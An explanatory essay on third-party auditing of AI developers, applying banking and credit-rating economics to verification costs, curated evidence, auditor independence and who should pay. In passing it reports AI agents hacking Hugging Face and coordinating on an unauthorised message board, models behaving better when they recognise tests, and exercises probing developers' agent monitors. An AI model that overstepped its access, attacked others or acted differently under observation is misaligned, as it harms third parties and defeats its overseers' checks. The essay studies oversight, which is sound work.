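# Third-party auditing of AI systems as an intermediary: verification costs and curated evidence

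## What third-party auditors of AI do, and for whom

In third-party auditing of AI, an outside body (the auditor) examines the systems, practices or safety claims of an AI company (the developer) and reports its findings to others. An outside body that only tests models is called an evaluator. Customers, insurers, investors, regulators and sometimes rival developers act on the report, and are called the relying parties. The field is young and small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent checks of AI companies, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Nearly all of them need a developer's consent to see anything that an ordinary user cannot.

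### A claim that outsiders cannot check

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows something that matters to the other, and the other can't easily find it out. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get dangerous answers from its model, such as a recipe for a poison. A hospital has to decide whether to give the model to its staff, an insurer whether to cover the hospital and at what price, and a regulator whether to step in.

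The figure may be true and still be of little use to the hospital, the insurer and the regulator. The developer's own staff may have written the attempts in an afternoon, or practised attackers may have spent a month on them. The model tested may not be the one on sale. Someone also had to decide whether an answer with one step missing counts as blocked. And if every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The developer knows these things or can look them up, but the other three cannot.

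Everyone who relies on a developer's claims could investigate them alone, but each would bear the same verification cost, the cost of finding out whether a claim is true, and most would not bother. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect adverse selection in such a market, because careful developers pay for real safeguards while careless ones make similar claims for less. A hospital that cannot tell an honest 99% claim from a dishonest one has no reason to pay more for the system with the honest claim. They add that some insurers already refuse to cover any AI-related harm because the risks are new and there is little data on them.

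### Why developers cannot simply publish everything

Publishing the test questions, the model's answers and the design of the filter would let everyone judge the developer's claims, but a list of the 1% of attempts that got through would also show people how to get past the filter. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default. According to a summary by its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, it still would have evaluators withhold sensitive weapons and cyber data and what they learn about defeating safeguards. Published test questions can also leak into the training of later models, which spoils the test.

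Commercial secrets are another obstacle, and a harder one to judge from outside. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it will not publicly share computing power and training information. Outsiders can need such details. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk.

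Most readers, including most hospital administrators, could not evaluate much of the material even if they had all of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents and whether their developers might lose control of them, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a survey about use of the models inside the company. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". It found that the report did not support its conclusion, but accepted that conclusion based on other evidence, including METR's own tests.

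### From evidence to report

An auditor reads confidential material under a promise of secrecy, then publishes its conclusion and as much of its reasoning as it safely can. To keep this promise, METR puts new staff through mock questioning so they can practise not answering, and lets only the researchers on a given evaluation see what an unreleased model writes (METR, 2026).

What reaches the hospital has then travelled along a chain:

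developer → evidence → auditor → report → relying party

Information can drop out or change at every link, beginning with what the developer hands over. The developer could show the auditor only the attempts in English, where its filter works best. This would be curated evidence, in which every record is genuine but the selection misleads. It could also fabricate evidence by altering the records or supplying results from another model. A narrow assignment can leave gaps even without bad intent. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to analyse the incident but to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events fell in that week, but readers depend largely on OpenAI's own post-mortem for what came before and after.

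Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and few days to work, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that this can make their evaluations less rigorous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the company's Astra model before release. It got four, according to NPR. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

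Auditors can also miss evidence. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face hack had six days on OpenAI's premises and a large volume of records to analyse. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

The auditor then writes up the findings, and the developer may have a say in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes this stage unusually frankly. Each company could redact non-public details, and could withdraw partway through without METR disclosing it. METR left out some unflattering remarks that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had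 affected such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of the companies had the right to approve the final text. Still, readers cannot know what an auditor with less need for good relations would have published.

People who rely on an audit may see only the developer's summary of it. Developers issue a "system card" with most new models, and it often mentions outside tests but gives little detail about how the evaluators ran them. Some companies go further. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised 100% accuracy, measured by a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union, and left out the legal and ethical objections to how it had obtained its photographs. Audit results also go out of date. If an auditor confirms the 99% figure in March and the developer updates the model in June, the hospital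 learns little from the audit about the updated version.

### Who checks, and what they check

Internal checks are done by the developer's own staff, who know the systems best but also have colleagues and a launch date to consider. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* suggests that internal auditors may show "anticipatory obedience" even in well-meaning companies. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is an outside evaluator, but there are documented cases of pressure on internal researchers. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

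A commissioned check is done by an outside firm that the developer hires, as Anthropic did with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when Anthropic announced the payment, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. Many people would call Accenture a third party, but Raji and colleagues reserve the word "external" for those with no employment or contractual tie to the company, which excludes hired auditors.

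Here, an independent check means one done by a body that the developer neither employs nor pays. Academics and journalists have done some of the most consequential checks. For years the US standards institute, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups. The finding that systems could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men came after an outside study called Gender Shades. Such outsiders can usually examine only what is public. METR has more access but is slightly less independent. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but says it makes significant use of free tokens, which let it run the companies' models without charge.

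Checks also differ in what they cover. In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and studies its responses. To test the 99% claim, the evaluator would write new attempts and count how many get through. The result holds for the test conditions but may not hold far beyond them, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them.

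In a review of a developer's own risk report, the auditor checks whether the evidence supports the company's argument. For its first review of this kind, in October 2025, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In an incident investigation, the auditor starts with something that has gone wrong and looks for the causes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish how OpenAI's agents had come to coordinate the Hugging Face attack on an unauthorised message board.

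The broadest audit covers the whole organisation. At this level, the auditor of the 99% claim would also ask who can switch the filter off for a favoured customer, whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether the company uses a version without safeguards internally. Apollo Research lists training design, deployment, security and governance as subjects for audit alongside the AI system itself.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard definitions for auditing terms. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either or both. In a frontier AI audit, an outside body rigorously checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access"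 to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, under their demanding definition, did not yet exist as of December 2025. Yet they also counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. These levels grade how much confidence an audit justifies and how little it relies on the developer's word. The two statements can be reconciled because they present AAL-1 roughly as a start on the practice they have in mind.

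### From informal pilots to embedded assessors

OpenAI traces its support for independent evaluation to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, did some of that early testing. In a statement from its early years, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered all of the work, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a decision about release. METR's access was also too limited. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems than the ones they tested.

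The role has grown a great deal since. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, runs from comments on policy proposals in 2023 to risk-report reviews, testimony to the US Senate, and two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Some evaluators now work inside developers as embedded assessors, with part of an employee's access. Six METR staff have been embedded at Anthropic since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Teams from four organisations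 are embedded at OpenAI under the agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR's old reasons for refusing the word "audited" are a fair way to judge how much auditing has changed. Secrecy has eased the most, since METR now publishes its assessments and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Auditors have far deeper access than in 2023, though it varies between agreements. Developers' obligations to act on a bad finding have changed much less. Several developers signed a promise at the White House in the autumn of 2026 to work with outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and Apollo Research argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them if they are to make AI safer.

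### The comparison with finance

Lenders faced the same difficulty long before AI models existed. A bank pools its depositors' savings, chooses the borrowers and monitors them, so that the depositors don't have to. An accounting firm examines a company's books and gives an opinion on the published accounts, for investors who will never see the books. A rating agency studies a borrower and summarizes the risk of default as a grade that any buyer of the borrower's bonds can read. All of them are intermediaries that do for many people what each would otherwise have to do alone.

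An AI auditor looks most like an accounting firm, since it produces an opinion based on private records. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic prefers to compare its embedded assessors with the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank's examiners are sent by the regulator.

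The bank has its own loan at stake, so it loses money if it misjudges a borrower. An auditor who wrongly confirms the 99% has lent nothing, and the hospital and its insurer bear the first losses. Even with banks, depositors cannot easily see whether anyone has checked the borrowers, and economists developed the theory of delegated monitoring from this problem.

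## How one auditor can save many parties the cost of checking

In 1984, the economist Douglas Diamond set out the theory of delegated monitoring to explain why banks exist. Savers could in principle lend directly to businesses, so a bank is worth using only if it saves them more than it costs.

Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, reduces the answer to one condition. Handing the checking to an intermediary pays when

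K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

Here K is the cost of one check, m is the number of parties who would each have to make one, and S is the loss that checking would prevent. D is the delegation cost, which is the cost of making sure the intermediary does the work and reports truthfully. Without an intermediary, the parties could all check for themselves, at a cost of m × K, or they could all skip checking and bear the loss S. The right-hand side is the smaller of these two amounts.

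If D were zero, one check would always be cheaper than 40. But the people who delegate can't see what the intermediary saw, and may not be able to tell whether it looked. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) imagines a banker who agrees with a borrower and the borrower's brother-in-law to tell the depositors that there is less money than there is. The bank was supposed to deal with the borrower's temptation to cheat, but the depositors now have to worry that the banker will cheat them too.

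### Forty customers and one audit

Take some invented figures. Forty hospitals, insurers and other customers want to know whether a developer's safeguards really block 99% of dangerous requests. Each could investigate for $0.5 million, or $20 million in all. An auditor could do the job once for $4 million, and overseeing the auditor would cost another $1 million. The shared audit costs $5 million and saves $15 million. (Diamond uses the same K for everyone. Here the audit costs eight times as much as a customer's own check, because the auditor digs deeper, but it only has to happen once.)

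On these figures, the audit would be cheaper than 40 separate checks until D reached $16 million, but this comparison overstates the audit's value because the 40 checks would probably never happen. Suppose a check would spare each customer an expected loss of $0.3 million. None would spend $0.5 million to avoid that loss, so without an auditor they would all take the risk, and S is 40 × $0.3 million, or $12 million. The audit then saves $7 million, and it stops being worthwhile once D passes $8 million.

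D must also include the harm from bad audits that oversight fails to prevent. If the auditor does careless work a quarter of the time, and careless work prevents no losses, a quarter of the $12 million loss remains. This adds $3 million to D and cuts the saving from $7 million to $4 million. The saving could be even smaller, since customers who believe a careless report may skip precautions they would otherwise take.

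The table counts only the money saved on checks that the audit replaces, so the number of customers who would have checked without the audit matters as much as D.

| Customers who would have checked | Cost of their checks | Saving if D is $1 million | Saving if D is $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $20 million | $15 million | $12 million |
| 20 | $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| 10 | $5 million | 0 | −$3 million |
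| 5 | $2.5 million | −$2.5 million | −$5.5 million |

With fewer than ten such customers, the audit costs more than the checks it replaces, even when D is low. It can still be worth buying if it protects others who would not check for themselves. Suppose five large insurers would each lose $1.2 million by trusting a false claim, and 35 small clinics would each lose $0.1 million. Without an auditor, the insurers spend a total of $2.5 million on checks, while the clinics do not check and lose a total of $3.5 million. Together that is $6 million, so a $5 million audit saves $1 million, but only because it protects the clinics.

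The market for AI audits is probably closer to this last case than to the first. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to help most where an organisation has little AI expertise, and such an organisation is unlikely to have run a serious check itself. So the main benefit of an auditor may be checks that would not otherwise happen. Estimates that multiply the price of a private investigation by the number of customers will therefore exaggerate the savings.

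Some checking can't be shared because different parties have different concerns, such as a hospital that worries about wrong doses and an insurer that worries about the largest claim it might have to pay. Brundage and colleagues describe the audit of a developer as "upstream" of all the products built on its models, and would add separate assessments for particular sectors and uses. If each of the 40 customers in the earlier example still spent $0.1 million on its own questions, the saving would fall from $7 million to $3 million.

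### Why a bank with many loans needs little watching

The $1 million for oversight in the example was only an assumption. Diamond's main achievement was explaining why D can be small for a bank, and his explanation depends on the bank having many different borrowers.

In Diamond's 1996 version, a business needs $1 million and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The business will bring in $1.4 million with a probability of 80%, and $1 million otherwise, but only the owner sees which. An owner who promised the savers a share of the profits would always report a bad year, so the savers demand a fixed sum and close the business if they don't get it. In a bad year the business can't pay, and Diamond assumes that closing it destroys everything, so the savers have to charge 31.25% to earn 5% on average. The $1 million is lost one time in five, so the average loss, S, is $200,000.

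A saver who monitored the business could tell whether it had really had a bad year or was lying, and could accept $1 million when the business had no more to pay. But monitoring costs each saver $200, twice what each can lend, so 10,000 savers would spend $2 million in total.

A banker could monitor the business for everyone at a cost of $200. But if the bank has made only this one loan, a bad year for the business leaves the bank unable to pay its depositors the more than $1 million it promised them. The depositors don't know whether the banker was unlucky or dishonest, so they have to close the bank exactly as often as they would have closed the business. Delegation has then gained nothing, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) notes in its account of the theory.

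If the bank makes a second loan, to a business that does well or badly independently of the first, it fails only when both have a bad year. This lowers its chance of failure from 20% to 4%, because when just one business has a bad year, the other loan covers the shortfall. The bank can then lend at 18.875% and still leave the banker enough profit to make monitoring worthwhile. Diamond puts D at about $141,000 per loan, counting the bank's whole expected cost of failure against each loan. If the two loans share that cost, D is about $101,000. Either way, it is less than the $200,000 that monitoring saves. As the bank adds more independent loans, D falls towards zero.

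The depositors never find out which businesses had a good year, and they don't need to. A bank that does its job and holds many independent loans can almost always pay, so if it doesn't pay, the banker is almost certainly to blame. Depositors can threaten to close the bank if it doesn't pay, without much risk of punishing an honest banker. Because of that threat, they don't need a second layer of inspectors to check the banker.

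If the two businesses always had their bad years together, the bank would fail one time in five again, and the second loan would not have made it any safer. Something like this happened in 2008 and 2009. Diamond recalls that when house prices fell, mortgage defaults became much more correlated, and pooling the mortgages gave almost no protection. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the 1984 theory recommends that the bank hedge shared risks in the market where it can and keep some capital of its own against the rest. It shouldn't keep too much, because it monitors out of fear of failure.

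### An auditor with four similar clients

An AI auditor's customers would also like to judge the auditor by its results instead of inspecting its work. But METR's risk report of early 2026 covered only four companies, and few others develop frontier models. These companies build similar models, and an auditor is likely to use many of the same tests on all of them. If those tests miss a flaw in one company's model, they may well miss it in the others.

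Customers can learn more from an auditor's record when it covers many unrelated audits. Suppose that a careful auditor wrongly approves one system in 20, and a careless auditor one in five. After 100 unrelated audits, the careful auditor will have made about five mistakes and the careless one about 20, so anyone who keeps count can tell them apart. After only four unrelated audits, the careful auditor still has a clean record 81% of the time, and the careless one 41%. If the four clients are so alike that the auditor is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, those chances rise to 95% and 80%, and customers would learn very little from a clean record.

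Even this assumes that the auditor's mistakes are discovered. When a bank can't pay its depositors, the failure is public, but a wrongly approved AI system may cause no visible harm for years, or may cause harm that nobody traces back to the flaw the auditor missed.

So Diamond's argument for a small D mostly fails for frontier AI auditors. In *Monitoring the monitor*, Krasa and Villamil (1992) studied a version of the problem in which the intermediary has too few clients to spread its risks fully, so someone must monitor the intermediary too. An AI auditor therefore needs direct oversight or checks that use varied methods. A second auditor with different methods would reduce the risk from a shared blind spot, roughly as hedging reduces risk for a bank. In the example with 40 identical customers, a second $4 million audit would bring the total to $9 million, still less than the $12 million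 at risk, but the money would be wasted if the second auditor ran the same tests.

An auditor also benefits from having similar clients. Millon and Thakor (1985), in *Moral Hazard and Information Sharing*, modelled people who certify what firms are worth and whose pay depends on imperfect later checks of their work, which is much closer to auditing than to banking. By forming an agency, the certifiers spread the risk that one of these checks goes against them, and they can share what they learn. They found that spreading the risk was not enough by itself to justify the agency, so the sharing matters. An AI auditor that discovers a weakness in one developer's monitoring knows what to look for at the next, and that knowledge is more useful the more alike the developers are. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect auditors with several clients to notice patterns and pass on good practices, as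 far as confidentiality allows.

### Selling an opinion instead of making a loan

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, Financial Intermediation*, gave two reasons why a bank might use what it learns about borrowers to make its own loans instead of selling the information. First, buyers can pass the information on to others, often without making it less useful to themselves, so the seller collects only part of what it is worth. Second, buyers find it hard to tell good information from bad, so they will pay only for average quality, which isn't enough to cover the costs of a firm that does careful research. As the careful firms give up, average quality falls until only poor information is for sale.

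A firm that buys and holds assets based on its own research avoids both difficulties. It earns its return from the assets, which nobody can copy, and outsiders have a reason to think the research is good when the firm's owners invest their own money.

An AI auditor does not have that solution. Once the audit of the 99% claim is public, a hospital that paid nothing can read it as easily as one that helped fund it. The hospital will also struggle to tell whether the auditor spent a month or an afternoon attacking the filter. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, since a careful auditor could charge more for a higher level. But they would help only if somebody checks that auditors have earned the levels they advertise.

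Accountants and rating agencies are in the same position. Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1984), in *Information Reliability and a Theory of Financial Intermediation*, gave a more encouraging account of businesses that sell information. They worked out when information producers do better as a coalition, and found that a coalition can leave society better off if outsiders are poorly informed and the information might be unreliable. This gain doesn't depend on lower transaction costs, the usual explanation for middlemen at the time. The result supports using auditing firms rather than lone experts, but a hospital would still need a way to decide which firm to believe.

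Accountants and rating agencies stake their reputations instead of money. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher calls such bodies gatekeepers, and her *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) sets out the usual argument that a firm with many clients gains little by covering up for one of them and risks losing the trust that all its other business depends on. She also lists the objections. Often nobody can reliably tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed. One client's fees can come to matter more to the firm than its reputation, and in a boom investors may not care much about reputation at all. Critics point to the rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis. The first two objections apply to an AI auditor with four clients from the start, and conflicts of interest over payment can raise D further.

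The law could make auditors risk their own money by holding them liable for wrong opinions. Some scholars want financial gatekeepers to be strictly liable, meaning the gatekeepers would have to pay even if they had not been negligent. Langenbucher argues that this is the wrong rule for AI. She prefers accrediting auditors, requiring them to be independent, and setting up a body inside the client, similar to a company's audit committee, that can translate between the lawyers and the engineers. These safeguards also cost money, and that cost belongs in D.

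An insurer that examines an AI system before covering it comes closest to Diamond's bank, because it pays out if its assessment is wrong. But if its many customers all use the same model, one flaw could bring in all the claims at once, which is the same problem a bank has when its loans are correlated.

### One reader for a secret

Banks and accountants also handle confidential information, but secrecy matters more in AI auditing because the evidence may include ways to defeat a safeguard. Using a single auditor limits how many parties see that evidence, a benefit that Diamond's inequality leaves out.

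Suppose each outside organisation that reads a secret file has a 1% chance of leaking it. With 40 independent readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If a leak would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million with one auditor and about $33 million if all 40 customers investigate for themselves. That difference is larger than any of the labour savings in the earlier examples.

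The developer bears much of this loss, and no sensible developer would let 40 customers read the file. Customers therefore can't each check secret evidence themselves, and m × K drops out of the comparison. The alternative to an audit is no check at all, so we compare the audit's cost with S. Secrecy is a stronger argument for auditors than avoiding duplicated work, because customers couldn't replace the auditor even with unlimited budgets.

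Secrecy also makes the auditor harder to check. If the hospital can't see the file, it can't tell whether the auditor read it carefully, so the secrecy that keeps the risk of a leak at 1% also raises D. One break-in at an auditor that works for four developers could also expose the secrets of all four.

Letting a second reader see the full report is a reasonable compromise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator see the full text. If each reader has the same 1% chance of leaking it, adding a regulator raises the risk from 1% to about 2%, but it also lets someone outside the company judge whether the auditor's conclusions follow from the evidence.

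### What audits cost, and when governments should do them

A real audit could cost much less than the $4 million in the example if it is a short test by a few people, or far more if it examines a whole company. Brundage and colleagues say that the cost rises with the level of assurance, because the auditor has to check more claims directly. They expect automation to reduce some of the cost but not all of it.

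The $71 million that METR raised in commitments in 2026 would pay for about 17 audits at $4 million each. If Anthropic and Accenture each spend the $1 billion they expect to invest over five years, their combined $400 million a year would pay for 100 such audits annually. However, they describe the money as going into evaluation capacity in general. By contrast, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three people six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total, plus the tokens their AI agents used.

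In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) suggest that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call their estimates rough first approximations. At the $122,000 salary they list for an analyst in nuclear cybersecurity, 300 employees would cost about $37 million a year in pay alone, and AI specialists may well cost more.

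The estimate comes from a study of nine auditing regimes, most of them American. These regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each, Stein and colleagues scored how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how sensitive the information is, and how costly it is to verify that a company follows the rules. They then looked at who designs the audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

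Governments tend to do more of the auditing work where these scores are high and a few companies dominate the market. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly judges the auditors. Private firms also do most of the auditing of annual reports, where there are many companies to cover, the information is less sensitive and the work requires no long trials.

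Diamond's inequality may explain the pattern, although Stein and colleagues don't derive it that way. When a claim is expensive to verify, checking whether the auditor verified it properly is also expensive, so D is high. An auditor with less reason to cheat is then worth paying for, even if it is slower or less flexible. There are few frontier developers, which makes a private auditor's record hard to judge but also makes a public body more practical, because it has fewer companies to cover.

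The study can't show that public audits work better, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective any of the regimes were, and with nine cases they could find associations but not causes. History and politics also shaped who audits what. Verification cost alone doesn't explain the pattern. Stein and colleagues rated that cost only medium in nuclear cybersecurity, where public bodies judge the audits, while the possible harm and the sensitivity of the information were both high.

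For AI they recommend a division of labour. Public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals or sensitive information. Private auditors, under public oversight, could examine a company's governance and security and run black-box tests, in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs. The auditing of annual accounts, the most familiar kind of private auditing, is therefore a poor guide to the most intrusive AI audits, which are more like aircraft certification. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on private auditors, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. But they too want a government-backed body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

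### Why too little checking gets done

An audit can be worth more than it costs and still not happen. In the example with five insurers and 35 clinics, a $5 million audit replaced $6 million of checks and losses. The insurers could do their own checks for $2.5 million, so together they won't pay more than that for the audit. The clinics would have to pay the other $2.5 million, about $71,000 each. The audit is worth $100,000 to each clinic, but a clinic keeps more of that if the others pay and it reads the report for free. If enough of them reason this way, nobody commissions the audit.

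A published audit is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep people who haven't paid from using it. Markets usually supply too little of such goods.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as computing power grows, having AI do a task becomes ever cheaper, but checking the result still takes scarce human time. They note that the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. For longer and more important tasks, a company that skips the checks keeps the profit, while other people share the risk. Using unverified AI can therefore be rational for each company even when it is bad for everyone collectively. Catalini, Hui and Wu want governments to treat verification infrastructure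 as a public good and make companies liable for more of the harm they cause.

This adds a second group of people who benefit without paying. The clinics could read the report and act on it, but a patient, or a company attacked by someone else's AI agent, may be safer because of the audit without ever having heard of it. S leaves out their losses if it counts only the developer's customers, so even customers who could agree to share the bill would buy less auditing than society needs.

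The paper's prediction comes from a theoretical model and depends on how slowly the cost of checking falls. If auditors could safely hand most of their work to AI, the gap between doing and checking would grow more slowly. Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on this, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks and so create false confidence. The two systems' errors would then be correlated, like the loans discussed earlier.

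The public-good argument supports funding audits through taxes, donations or an industry levy. Without such funding, the developer has the strongest reason to cover the missing $2.5 million. Leland and Pyle observed that sellers with better-than-average risks want buyers to know it. Similarly, a developer whose safeguards block 99% of attacks would gladly pay someone to confirm that figure, but a developer whose safeguards block fewer would also like to have the 99% figure confirmed.

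## Who pays and chooses the auditor

A developer that pays for an audit usually also chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. Suppose an auditor charges $4 million a year and finds that the developer's safeguards block only 95% of dangerous requests, when the developer has announced 99%. An honest report may cost the auditor next year's $4 million. If a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $30 million in lost business, lying costs $3 million on average, which is less than the contract is worth.

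Reputation and legal liability can raise the $30 million an auditor would lose if caught favoring the developer, and inspections of auditors can raise the 10% chance of being caught. If someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's $4 million in fees no longer depends on pleasing the developer.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious. That bias could affect the many small judgements in an audit, such as whether an answer with one step missing counts as dangerous. The client may also control what the public sees. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells hiring software, and argue that a company can manipulate its consultants' work by controlling how their findings are released.

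### When competition between auditors helps

Economists have found that competition among auditors can make their reports either more informative or less. It might help because customers could ignore the reports of lax auditors.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that find out what sellers know about their own products and then choose what to tell buyers. A certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

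An invented example shows how a certificate that reveals almost nothing can be so profitable. Suppose AI systems are worth between $0 and $100,000 to a customer, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows a system's value. The certifier charges just under $50,000 and certifies every system that isn't worthless. Customers assume that uncertified systems are worthless, so every seller who can get a certificate buys one. Certified systems then sell for their average value of $50,000, and nearly all of that goes to the certifier. If the certifier published exact values instead, its most profitable fee would be $25,000. Only the better half of sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn a quarter as much.

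Lizzeri found that competition between auditors can lead to full disclosure. Roughly, a rival can attract the sellers of the best systems by offering to publish their exact values for a lower fee. When those sellers leave, the vague certificate is worth less to the sellers who remain, and the next best have a reason to leave too.

Published audit results can be inflated even when every auditor is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2008), a seller collects several ratings and publishes the best. Suppose the true figure for a developer's safeguards is 97%, and each honest auditor is equally likely to report one point too much or one point too little. A developer that hires two auditors and publishes the better result can announce 98% three times out of four. If the system is so complex that auditors are typically three points off, the published figure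 will average 98.5%. If it is so simple that every auditor gets 97%, hiring a second auditor doesn't raise the published figure. Skreta and Veldkamp use the growing complexity of assets to explain why credit ratings became inflated only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, also let the raters lie. In their model, a rater investigates an investment, shows the issuer a proposed rating, and gets paid only if the issuer publishes it. Some investors take ratings at face value. A rater loses some of its reputation if it gives a good rating to an investment that then defaults. Under a broad range of conditions, two raters serve the market worse than one, because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating. Raters are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting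 and fewer defaults expose bad ratings, and for clients who bring a lot of business.

These models give different results because their assumptions differ about what sellers can hide and what buyers believe. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier commits in advance to a rule about what it will publish, and buyers treat a missing certificate as bad news. In the shopping models, the seller sees the rating first and can withhold it, and some buyers never ask whether there were other ratings. Bouvard and Levy (2018) similarly find that competition disciplines certifiers when each seller can use only one of them, but makes matters worse when sellers can hold several certificates.

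A developer that can commission three confidential audits and publish one is in the second situation. Bolton and colleagues propose that clients pay before they see the result, and that every rating a client orders be published. Paying in advance removes the rater's reason to inflate the rating, but the publication rule is still needed to stop clients from shopping around. They add that a rater who has already been paid may work less carefully, so it is important that someone oversees the methods.

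### Mortgage ratings and Arthur Andersen

In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Profits at Moody's, one of these agencies, tripled between 2002 and 2006. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, said that a bank paid only if it got the rating it wanted, and could otherwise adjust the numbers or try a competitor.

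Bolton and colleagues collect evidence that fits their model. Agencies often adjusted the results of their own risk models, usually to give a better rating. Ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, and large issuers got more favourable ratings than small ones. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 banks arranged 80% of the business, so an agency had good reason to fear losing any of them. In corporate bonds, the quality of ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. This evidence doesn't prove that shopping for ratings inflated them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition alone keeps raters honest.

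After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, was abandoned by its other clients. The policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, treats this punishment as the exception. Governments have since deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Andersen's punishment also came too late to help Enron's investors.

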